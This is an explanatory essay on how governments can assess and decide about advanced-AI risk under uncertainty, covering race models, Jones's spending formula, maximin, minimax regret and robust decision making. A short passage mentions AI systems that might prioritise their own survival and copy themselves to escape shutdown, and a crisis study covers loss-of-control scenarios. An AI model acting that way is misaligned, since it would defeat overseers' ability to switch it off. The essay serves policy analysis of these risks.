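A government can often act on a risk before it understands it. People who confuse whether a risk can be controlled with whether uncertainty about it can be reduced might wrongly conclude that the government should wait for research. Touzet and colleagues expect most uncertainty about advanced AI to be epistemic, meaning that more knowledge could reduce it, but the research may take longer than the government has. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) advises decision-makers to manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of relying on science to reduce all of it.

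Attributing failures to chance can also hide a shared cause. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. If five companies rely on the same monitoring method and it has an undiscovered flaw, their failures may look like five separate accidents, although a single study that found the flaw could have prevented them all.

### Three ways to draw the line

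Decision analysts draw a tree in which squares stand for choices and circles for chance events. They take the probability-weighted average of the outcomes at each circle and pick the best branch at each square.

Separating the two prevents the common mistake of assigning probabilities to one's own decisions. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent under unrestricted development and 2 per cent with required safeguards. An insurer who sees a 40 per cent chance that the government will require safeguards can estimate the overall risk as 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5, or 3.8 per cent. This is a sensible forecast because the insurer doesn't control the government's decision. But the government needs to compare 2 per cent with 5 per cent, and the average is useless to it because it treats the government's own decision as a matter of chance.

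The research organisation RAND offers a fuller scheme in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. They developed it for very long-range policy and applied it to keeping economic growth compatible with a healthy environment. It has four categories, known by the letters XLRM:

| Category | What belongs in it | In the AI example |
|---|---|---|
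| **Outside uncertainties (X)** | Factors beyond the decision-maker's control that may decide whether a strategy succeeds | What foreign developers do; how hard it is to make AI safe |
| **Policy levers (L)** | Near-term actions that the decision-maker could take | Safety tests, security rules, monitoring, a halt |
| **Relationships (R)** | How the factors affect one another | How much testing lowers the risk; how a halt at home changes the pace abroad |
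| **Measures (M)** | Standards for ranking the results | Deaths, income, years of life, who gains and who loses |

Two of the outside uncertainties listed in the environmental study are easy to overlook. One is the cost and effectiveness of the policies themselves. A government can require monitoring, but whether the monitors will catch a dangerous model is uncertain and outside its control. The other is future decision-makers, whose information, values and abilities may differ from today's. The government in the example chooses a policy for ten years, but it may lose an election in the third year.

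RAND also distinguishes shaping actions, meant to influence which future happens, from hedging actions, which reduce the damage if a bad future happens. A treaty with other countries that train advanced AI would be a shaping action, and the hospital backups would be a hedge. A shaping action aimed at something the assessor has put under X needs an explanation of how it would work.

Companies often use a simpler scheme. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, sort a company's risks into three categories, each with its own response. (This is Robert Kaplan, a professor of accounting, and not the nuclear consultant of Kaplan and Garrick.)

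- **Preventable risks** arise inside the company and bring it no strategic benefit, such as an employee who pays bribes. The company should try to eliminate them with rules, training and audits.
- **Strategy risks** are ones that a company accepts for the sake of a return, as a bank does when it lends money. The company should make them less likely and prepare to contain the damage.
- **External risks** come from events that the company can't influence, such as natural disasters and political upheavals. It should try to foresee them and limit their impact.

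For an AI developer, the misconfigured test environments of 2026 were a preventable risk, releasing a more capable model is a strategy risk, and a war that cuts off the supply of chips is an external one.

The categories aren't completely rigid, because an organization may be able to manage its dependence on something it can't control. After the global financial crisis, the Indian company Infosys feared that rich countries would restrict work visas. It couldn't control foreign legislation, but it began to track how many of its employees had dual citizenship or existing permits to work abroad. It also adjusted its recruitment, and its dependence on foreign visa laws became manageable.

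The scheme also has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, it classifies risks from the company's point of view, so a developer could classify a risk of mass death as a strategy risk because the return is high, even though the people who would die never agreed to take it. Second, it treats rivals' actions as external risks, which may suit a small bookshop that can't influence Amazon but not a leading AI developer, which influences its rivals with every release.

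### Control depends on who decides

Whether an uncertainty counts as controllable depends on who is making the decision. The table gives a judgement of how much a leading developer, its government and a single citizen can do about each of five uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Developer | Government | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Will thieves steal the developer's most capable model?** | Large control: it runs the security | Some: it can set standards and inspect | None |
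| **How fast will AI advance?** | Large control over its own pace, some over the industry's | Large control at home, little abroad | Almost none |
| **Will foreign developers carry on if domestic ones stop?** | Little | Some, through treaties and trade | None |
| **Will today's safeguards work on much more capable models?** | Some: it can improve them and delay a release | Some: it can fund research and require tests | None |
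| **Will a particular worker lose income to automation?** | Little: it chooses what to sell | Some: it can pay for benefits and retraining | Some: the worker can save or retrain |

An assessment written for one of them can therefore mislead another. A government that copies a developer's risk register will list foreign developers as outside its control, although it could negotiate with their governments. A citizen who reads the government's assessment will find many measures they cannot take. The useful questions for the citizen are about the last row, such as whether to save more or learn another trade.

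A group can also control something that none of its members can control alone. A single vote almost never changes a policy, so each citizen can correctly treat AI policy as a given, but voters together can replace the government. Developers are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. According to Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter asking a government for tools to slow AI, even though people in their position might seem to control its pace as much as anyone does.

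### How rivals respond

A competitor may well react to a company's safety policy, whereas a storm doesn't change course in response to a sea wall. If the competitor does react, the company controls its own action but only part of the result.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this matters. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The first to finish is more likely to win commercial leadership. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company counts only its own loss, so each goes faster than it would if the three decided together.

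The race covers the same stretch of AI progress as the AI Futures Project's forecast. If the companies compete, it takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they all follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the probability is about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less.

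These figures are illustrations. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from that forecast, then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose that speed. The model shows how much more companies could control together than separately if they race and if slower development leaves time for useful safety research, but because Gan chose these inputs, it can't show that they will race.

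Safeguards may also reduce risk less than a limit on speed would. In Gan's model, making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent. In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from going faster as before.

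Rivals don't always make restraint pointless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. There are three main cases:

- If the danger is low, both firms race.
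- If it is intermediate, both may race or both may hold back, and either pattern can last.
- If it is high, racing no longer lasts, because each firm does better by holding back.

In the intermediate case, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The government may then have more influence than it seems to, because a believable agreement could move both firms from racing to restraint without changing the technology or the profits. Secrecy makes this harder, because the longer a firm can develop a model in private, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices and responds. Rules that require firms to disclose their internal progress could therefore let a government influence a rival's conduct that it would otherwise have to treat as fixed.

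The three cases describe firms that care only about profit. Firms that also cared about the lives at stake would hold back more readily, while a firm that underestimated the danger might race anyway.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a simplified race game with human players, unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race and on what their opponents had done. Once these were taken into account, a player's general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict unsafe choices. The game is very different from running a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that putting more cautious people in charge of AI companies would change less than altering the race they are in.

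### Forecasts that change the outcome

An assessment can affect what it describes. Suppose an assessor tells the government there is a 30 per cent chance that spies will steal a leading model within two years. The government pays for better security, and no theft happens. The forecast may have been right when the assessor made it, and useful because the government acted on it.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, if each firm reads that the other is certain to race, its sensible response is to race too. A government report that calls an AI race inevitable might make one more likely, even if its authors meant it as a warning.

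Assessors can reduce this problem by attaching a condition to each forecast. A forecast such as "There is a 30 per cent chance of theft if security stays as it is, and 10 per cent if companies meet the new standard" remains meaningful whatever the government does. The government can also compare the two numbers to see how much its decision matters.

### Safeguards that nobody has tried yet

The government may not find out whether a safeguard works until it is too late to choose another. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, explain why this is a particular problem for general-purpose AI, which people can use for tasks its developers never planned. We can foresee that criminals will try to make such a system write harmful software, but until millions of people have used it, we have no clear way to say how likely those criminals are to succeed.

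Widespread use provides the missing evidence but reduces a company's control over the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still repair a filter or withdraw the product. If people have downloaded the model, the company can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain in use. Testing with a small group of users first provides some of the evidence while the company can still act on it, but the group may not include anyone who is trying hard to cause harm.

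AI may also become harder to control as it becomes more capable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Such systems might prioritize their own survival and copy themselves to computers around the world. Anthropic has said that slowing the technology would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively.

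Nobody knows whether AI systems will behave this way, but an assessor can still record how long each form of control is likely to last. For example, the ability to switch a model off might last until the model can copy itself elsewhere, or until hospitals and power companies can no longer function without it. A government that plans to wait and see is assuming that it will still have its options later.

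A pause doesn't remove the danger from AI systems that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses while its AI is ahead of safety research remains exposed to disaster until the research catches up. A late pause therefore controls less of the risk than an early one.

### How much to spend when only part of the risk is controllable

Charles Jones, who modelled when to switch a dangerous AI off, has also built this limit on control into a formula. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and that it brings a single, one-time risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending on safety before then lowers the risk to

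δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- **δ₀** is the risk if nobody spends anything.
- **φ** (phi) is the share of that risk that spending can remove.
- **x** is the amount each person spends, and **N** is the number of people.
- **α** (alpha) describes how effective the spending is.

Spending cannot remove the risk in the term (1 − φ)δ₀. If δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is 0.5, the risk never falls below 0.5 per cent. The other term shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly.

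Jones first makes a rough calculation. The best amount to spend, as a share of what people consume, is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much a life is worth. Jones uses cautious values for all three:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The 1 per cent is the risk of extinction. The 180 is the standard American value of a statistical life, $10 million, divided by average yearly consumption of about $56,000. On these numbers, a country should spend at least about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

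In the main case of the full model, the best level of spending is much higher, at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the figure of 0.01 for how strongly the risk responds to spending, which Jones meant as a minimum. At the best level of spending, the full model's risk responds about 27 times as strongly as that.

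Jones describes effectiveness with ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that a country would eliminate by spending one year's GDP on it. In the main case ξ is 0.5, so each year's GDP spent this way halves the remaining removable risk. The table shows what happens when φ or ξ changes and everything else stays the same.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
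| **Main case (φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5)** | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| **Less of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2)** | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| **More of the risk is removable (φ = 0.8)** | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| **Spending is less effective (ξ = 0.2)** | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| **Spending is more effective (ξ = 0.8)** | 12.5% | 0.57% |

The more of the risk money can remove, the more a country should spend. But the best amount is largest when spending is moderately effective, because ineffective spending isn't worth much and a country needs less spending when it is highly effective.

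The two assumptions also reinforce each other. If φ alone is 0.2, the country should still spend 5.9 per cent of GDP, and if ξ alone is 0.2, it should spend 7.2 per cent. If both are 0.2, under Jones's formula it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would do less good than a dollar of ordinary consumption.

Nobody has measured φ or ξ, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent, the value of life, and the time until the risk arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent.

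The 8.1 per cent is the average of what countries should spend if each one knew its own φ and ξ. A real government has to choose one amount before it knows them. With the period fixed at ten years, Jones's equations and ranges then give a best amount of about 12 per cent. The government will waste this money if spending turns out to be pointless, but if it spends nothing, it will miss large benefits in the cases where spending would have worked. Both figures depend on Jones's ranges, which are guesses.

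Even so, the example's safeguards, which cost 1 per cent of GDP, are cheap by Jones's standard, provided they work at least as well per dollar as the spending in the model.

The share φ also depends on who is spending. Jones describes a single decision-maker with no rivals, while the government in the example can pay only for safety at home. If half of the risk that money could remove comes from foreign developers it cannot influence, its φ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its optimal spending falls from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP. An agreement that let it pay for safety research and inspections abroad would raise φ again.

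φ covers only the risk that spending can remove. Jones takes the development of AI as given, so the model doesn't include the option of a halt. That is reasonable for a question about budgets, but some of the risk that spending can't remove might disappear if nobody built the dangerous system. A government that is also considering a halt therefore shouldn't treat (1 − φ)δ₀ as the part of the risk it can't change.

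### Mistaking a choice for fate, and the reverse

An assessor who misjudges what can be controlled and what cannot can err in either direction. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent without safeguards or with safeguards that fail, and 2 per cent with safeguards that work. If safeguards have a 60 per cent chance of working, requiring them lowers the risk to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5, or 3.2 per cent, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost 30 trillion dollars, that reduction is worth 540 billion dollars, while the safeguards would cost 300 billion over ten years.

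An assessor who assumes that nobody can change the risk reports 5 per cent under both policies, so the safeguards look like a waste of money. If a second assessor assumes that we can choose whether the safeguards succeed, the reported risk with them falls to 2 per cent, and they look worth 900 billion. The second assessor is right to recommend the safeguards here, but would also recommend them at a cost of 800 billion, which is more than they are worth. This assessor would also see less need for a plan in case the safeguards fail.

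Assessors who treat a choice as outside anyone's control often give the same probability of catastrophe for every option. They may give odds on what their own reader will decide, or include only scenarios in which AI develops at full speed, so that every policy is about adapting. Another sign is that they argue stopping is pointless because others will carry on, without estimating how many would carry on, how fast, or whether they would respond to an offer. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one company does, though only partly.

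The opposite error is to treat something outside one's control as a choice. It appears in plans that work only if everything goes as intended. An assessor may list a safeguard and then count the risk as removed, without estimating the probability that the safeguard will fail. Or an assessor may recommend a worldwide halt as if the government could order one, without considering which countries would agree and how anyone would verify compliance. Such assessments usually include no fallback plan.

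Kaplan and Mikes note that people tend to overestimate their influence over events that depend heavily on chance. They also describe how managers respond to bad news by putting more money into a failing plan. A government that has announced that its safeguards make AI safe may similarly struggle to admit that they don't.

The same assessment can contain both errors, and they may favor the conclusion its author wants. A developer that wants to continue has reason to describe competition as unavoidable and the problem of making its own safeguards work as already solved. Someone campaigning for a halt has reason to say that developers choose to compete and that safeguards are certain to fail. The two could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which probabilities a decision can change.

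## Choosing when the probabilities are in doubt

After an assessor has separated what the government in the example can and can't control, the government still has to choose whether to tolerate the risk and leave development unrestricted, treat it by requiring safeguards, or terminate the activity by halting development. It can pick the option with the best average result if it trusts its probabilities. If it doubts them, it may prefer a rule that uses them less or not at all, and its choice of rule can then affect the decision as much as the facts do.

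### The example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the loss of 180 from a catastrophe, which is Jones's figure for the value of a life. Each number is what an option would be worth to a typical resident, measured in years of today's consumption per person, so a result of 20 is as good as 20 extra years of what people now consume. Zero is the baseline, in which AI becomes no more capable than it is today.

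Each row is a state of the world, meaning one way that the things outside the government's control could turn out.

| State of the world | Probability | Unrestricted | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powerful and dangerous AI; safeguards would work** | 1% | −180 | 17.9 | 0 |
| **Powerful and dangerous AI; safeguards would fail** | 1% | −180 | −180.1 | 0 |
| **Powerful and safe AI** | 48% | 20 | 17.9 | 0 |
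| **Modest impact** | 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |

Safeguards cost 1 per cent of GDP a year, or about 0.1 years of consumption over the decade. They also delay new products, which removes a tenth of AI's benefits and so reduces a gain of 20 to 18. Subtracting the cost leaves 17.9. A halt brings zero in every state, assuming for now that no other country continues developing AI.

The government should first discard any dominated option, meaning one that does no better than some other option in any state and does worse in at least one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that decision theorists agree on this step but disagree about what to do next. No option in the table is dominated. Unrestricted development is best if AI is safe or its impact is modest, safeguards are best if AI is dangerous and they work, and a halt is best if AI is dangerous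 and safeguards would fail. Manski adds that decision theory covers only the states somebody has listed, so none of the rules protects the government against a state missing from the table.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is its average result, weighted by the probabilities. For unrestricted development it is

0.01 × (−180) + 0.01 × (−180) + 0.48 × 20 + 0.50 × 2 = 7.0

The same sum gives 7.82 for safeguards and 0 for a halt, so safeguards win by 0.82.

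The government can ask how wrong its probabilities would have to be to change which option is best. Let d be the total probability that AI is dangerous, split equally between the two dangerous states, and keep modest impact at 50 per cent. The expected value is 11 − 200d for unrestricted development and 9.8 − 99d for safeguards. Unrestricted development is best if d is below about 1.2 per cent, safeguards are best between 1.2 and 9.9 per cent, and a halt is best above that. If safeguards weren't available, a halt would be better than unrestricted development when d is above 5.5 per cent.

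Published estimates of existential risk from AI range from below 1 to above 10 per cent, on both sides of these thresholds. The government can't use them directly because they cover periods longer than ten years, but disagreement on that scale would be enough to change its choice twice.

Doubt about AI's impact has a smaller effect. Suppose the probability of modest impact rises to 80 per cent and AI is still dangerous in 4 per cent of the cases where it is powerful. The overall probability of danger falls to 0.8 per cent, and the lead of safeguards over unrestricted development shrinks from 0.82 to 0.15. If the danger instead stays at 2 per cent of all cases, because criminals can misuse AI even if businesses hardly use it, the lead grows to 1.36.

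### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Maximizing expected value leads to strange choices when an outcome is very unlikely but the gain or loss would be enormous. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) describes the reward as 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but a large enough promised reward outweighs any doubt, so handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

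The government could face a similar problem. Suppose the assessor counts future generations and raises the loss from 180 to 180 million. A 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe then has an expected loss of 18, which is more than the 11 that unrestricted development would bring if it carried no danger. The decision would depend on a probability that nobody can distinguish from one a hundred times smaller.

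There is no painless way out. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three defects:

- It is reckless, and tells people to give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, and lets people pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
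- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Small risks can add up if an agency ignores probabilities below some limit, which is a common proposal. An agency that ignored every risk just under 1 in a million could approve 100,000 independent projects, each carrying such a risk, and accept about a 10 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes a practical compromise for American agencies. Agencies would still calculate costs and benefits, and wouldn't dismiss a risk only because it fell below an arbitrary limit. When a result depended on a very low probability of a very large loss, they would also have to justify the policy in words. Officials would then have to explain why a threat is credible, which Pascal's mugger could not do, but this doesn't solve the paradox.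 The paradox matters less in the example, because a 2 per cent danger is far from tiny.

### Whether to use probabilities at all

Another objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor made to estimates of extinction risk, is that nobody knows the probabilities. John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for matters such as the prospect of a European war: "We simply do not know." In *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

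Phillips-Robins gives the usual reply that every decision implies a rough probability, even if nobody states it. The economist Milton Friedman likewise said that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

Sunstein answers with the example of his two Labrador Retrievers. An observer could work out the probabilities implied by the dogs' decisions about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a minister's choice may imply a probability without giving anyone a reason to trust it.

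Both points are right, and the thresholds above let the government use them together. If it chooses safeguards by expected value, it has to defend only the claim that the danger is between 1.2 and 9.9 per cent, not that it is exactly 2 per cent. Sunstein's essay recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis, for cases where officials know a range but not the probabilities within it, and adds that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation.

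An assessor who has no idea of the probabilities might treat all the states as equally likely. At 25 per cent each, safeguards in the example have an expected value of about −36, and a halt has a much higher one. But the 25 per cent depends only on the number of rows. If the assessor split modest impact into ten versions, the danger would appear to shrink even though nothing real had changed.

### Maximin, the best worst case

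Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst results are −180 for unrestricted development, −180.1 for safeguards and 0 for a halt, so maximin picks the halt.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the maximin rule reasonable when three conditions hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees them, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner has used these conditions to defend precaution against environmental threats, adding that the threat must be realistic. In one of his examples, you choose between two gambles with unknown odds. The first gets you either $100 or shot, and the second gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth any real chance of being shot.

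The government's choice only partly fits these conditions. The worst outcome is unacceptable and the probabilities are doubtful, but the gains the government would give up are worth 20 years of consumption if AI is powerful and safe. Some of those gains may be medicines that people badly need.

Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since anyone following it would give up any gain to avoid any chance of the worst case. Sunstein rejects this objection when the probabilities are unknown, because nobody can then say that the worst case is unlikely. The objection holds when people know the probability is small. In the example, maximin would still require a halt if the danger were one in a billion.

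A more practical objection is that a country following maximin could run out of money. Suppose the country faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with less severe disasters that are 90 per cent likely. It would spend heavily on the possible catastrophes, and dealing with even one of them might leave nothing for the likely disasters.

Maximin can also recommend recklessness. If Parliament ruled out a halt, the rule would rank unrestricted development above safeguards, because its worst outcome is −180 rather than −180.1. Following it would mean giving up the chance that safeguards save everyone, in order to avoid the cost of safeguards in the case where everyone dies anyway.

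Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. According to the later essay, the rule is most reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than another's, their possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice a great deal. A government could apply that test much more easily to a particular use of AI than to AI as a whole. If a model were allowed to control nuclear weapons, for example, the worst-case harm would be enormous and the benefit over existing systems may be small.

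### Minimax regret

An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best option for that state. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Unlike maximin, this rule penalizes an option for missed benefits.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of wrong decisions about a proposed treaty that would ban work towards superintelligence. The consequence is extinction if countries wrongly refuse to sign. A country that wrongly stops work loses benefits and risks falling behind countries that carry on.

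For the example, subtracting each result from the best one in its row gives these regrets:

| State of the world | Unrestricted | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous; safeguards would work** | 197.9 | 0 | 17.9 |
| **Dangerous; safeguards would fail** | 180 | 180.1 | 0 |
| **Powerful and safe** | 0 | 2.1 | 20 |
| **Modest impact** | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| **Greatest regret** | **197.9** | **180.1** | **20** |

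Minimax regret also picks the halt, since losing 20 years of consumption is a much smaller mistake than losing 180. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. Here they disagree if a halt is unavailable. The greatest regret from safeguards then falls to 2.1, while the greatest regret from unrestricted development stays at 197.9, so minimax regret picks safeguards, which maximin rejects.

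Maximin and minimax regret also lead to different choices if other countries carry on. Suppose rivals build the same AI, so that a halt at home still leaves an even chance of catastrophe in both dangerous states, an expected loss of 90. The halt's greatest regret then rises to 107.9, in the state where safeguards would have worked. The greatest regret from safeguards falls to 90.1, because even a halt would no longer have kept people safe. Minimax regret therefore favours safeguards, while maximin still favours the halt, whose worst result of −90 is better than the worst result of either other option. Minimax regret switches to safeguards once the expected loss under a halt exceeds 81.1, which corresponds to about a 45 per cent chance that rivals cause the catastrophe anyway. A government that uses minimax regret therefore still needs to estimate at least one probability, the chance that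 rivals cause the catastrophe.

Manski also points out that minimax regret often recommends dividing people between options when a planner can do so. Suppose treatment A saves between 40 and 70 per cent of patients and treatment B between 20 and 80 per cent. Under maximin, everyone gets A. Under minimax regret, 56 per cent of patients get A and 44 per cent get B, which limits the damage if either treatment turns out to be the worse one. A government can't divide its residents this way when deciding whether to halt dangerous AI, but it can divide its research money among several safety methods.

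### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that does well enough in most plausible futures, even if it is the best in none of them. The government first has to say what is good enough. The table shows how many states each option in the original example does well enough in, under each of four possible standards.

| What counts as good enough | Unrestricted | Safeguards | Halt |
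|---|---|---|---|
| **People are no worse off than the baseline** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **People gain at least 1 year of consumption** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Regret is no more than 3** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Regret is no more than 20** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Safeguards win under two of the standards and the halt wins under the other two, so the choice of standard decides the matter.

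The government could count probability estimates instead of states, and choose the option that is good enough over the widest range of estimates. Suppose it wants an expected gain of at least 5. If the probability of modest impact is 50 per cent, unrestricted development meets this target as long as the total probability of danger is below 3 per cent, and safeguards meet it up to about 4.8 per cent. A halt never meets it. Safeguards are therefore the most robust option by this measure.

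### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who devised RAND's scheme for separating outside uncertainties from policy levers, built a larger method around this idea. In robust decision making, or RDM, analysts don't start by forecasting the future. They start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail:

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved list their goals, the options, the uncertainties and the ways these affect one another.
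2. **Run the options through many futures.** A computer model calculates how each option performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. **Find what makes an option fail.** A program searches the results for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The analysts show what someone would have to believe for each option to be the better choice.
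5. **Improve the options and repeat.** The new versions usually combine an action now, signs to watch for, and a planned response to each sign.

An early application compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of both. Its analysts measured each policy's regret in 1,611 futures (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020, *Tough enough?*). The combination did better than taxes alone unless climate damage was likely to be small or markets were likely to work much as textbooks assume. People who disagreed about the climate could therefore see which of their disagreements affected the choice of policy.

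Starting from a plan also requires less of experts. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of Boston's water supply. The analysts set a goal of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year, then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss it. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be "too dry" or "wet enough", which is much easier than predicting the weather in detail. The disadvantage is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a disastrous one.

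For the government in the example, the equivalent question is whether total danger is above or below 9.9 per cent, the point at which safeguards stop being the best option on average. An adaptive plan could require safeguards now, prepare a halt in case new evidence raises the estimate above that point, and relax the rules if the estimate falls below 1.2 per cent.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions in complex conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. It is still unclear whether RDM leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the method is too young to have a track record on long-term policy, where the results take decades to appear.

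### A trial on AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied the principles of RDM to AI emergencies in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments prepare too narrowly when they rank threats by likelihood. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate a virus like COVID-19 that people without symptoms can spread.

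The team asked what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. It covered four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, it picked three yes-or-no factors, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which produced just under 30 scenarios. The team wanted to avoid the bias of an older American set of planning scenarios, in which 12 of 15 concerned terrorism.

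Next, the team listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For each capability and scenario, it answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The team then scored effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. It had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

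The ratings let a government apply whichever rule it prefers:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| **No-regret** | It helps, without severe side effects |
| **Decisive only** | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| **Do no harm** | It helps, and costs only money and effort |
| **No substitute** | It helps, and the response fails without it |
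| **Worst case** | The same, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

"No-regret" here means useful in many futures and has nothing to do with the regret table above.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends them. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system in use was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share.

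The team thought that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what officials could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. The capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were all ways of containing AI, by cutting off its computing power, the models themselves, their use or the infrastructure they run on.

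Mengesha and colleagues call their ranking tentative, rightly, given how few ratings they have. They suggest that if the rules keep agreeing, a government could act before settling how much risk it accepts. Some of that agreement is built in, however, because every rule requires a capability to be at least partly effective, as measured by the same scores. The method also doesn't determine when to act, or whether to choose safeguards or a halt. It is most useful for deciding what to prepare under any of the three options, starting with which department would lead in each kind of crisis.

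### Whether "most futures" hides a probability

One of two questions that Mogensen and Thorstad raise about robust satisficing is whether it relies on unstated probabilities. An assessor who says that safeguards do well in three futures out of four has to decide how much each future counts, and counting them equally works much like giving each a 25 per cent chance. If the assessor split the future in which safeguards fail into two, one for theft and one for faulty monitoring, the score would fall to three out of five. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the mix of scenarios in their own study acts as a hidden set of weights.

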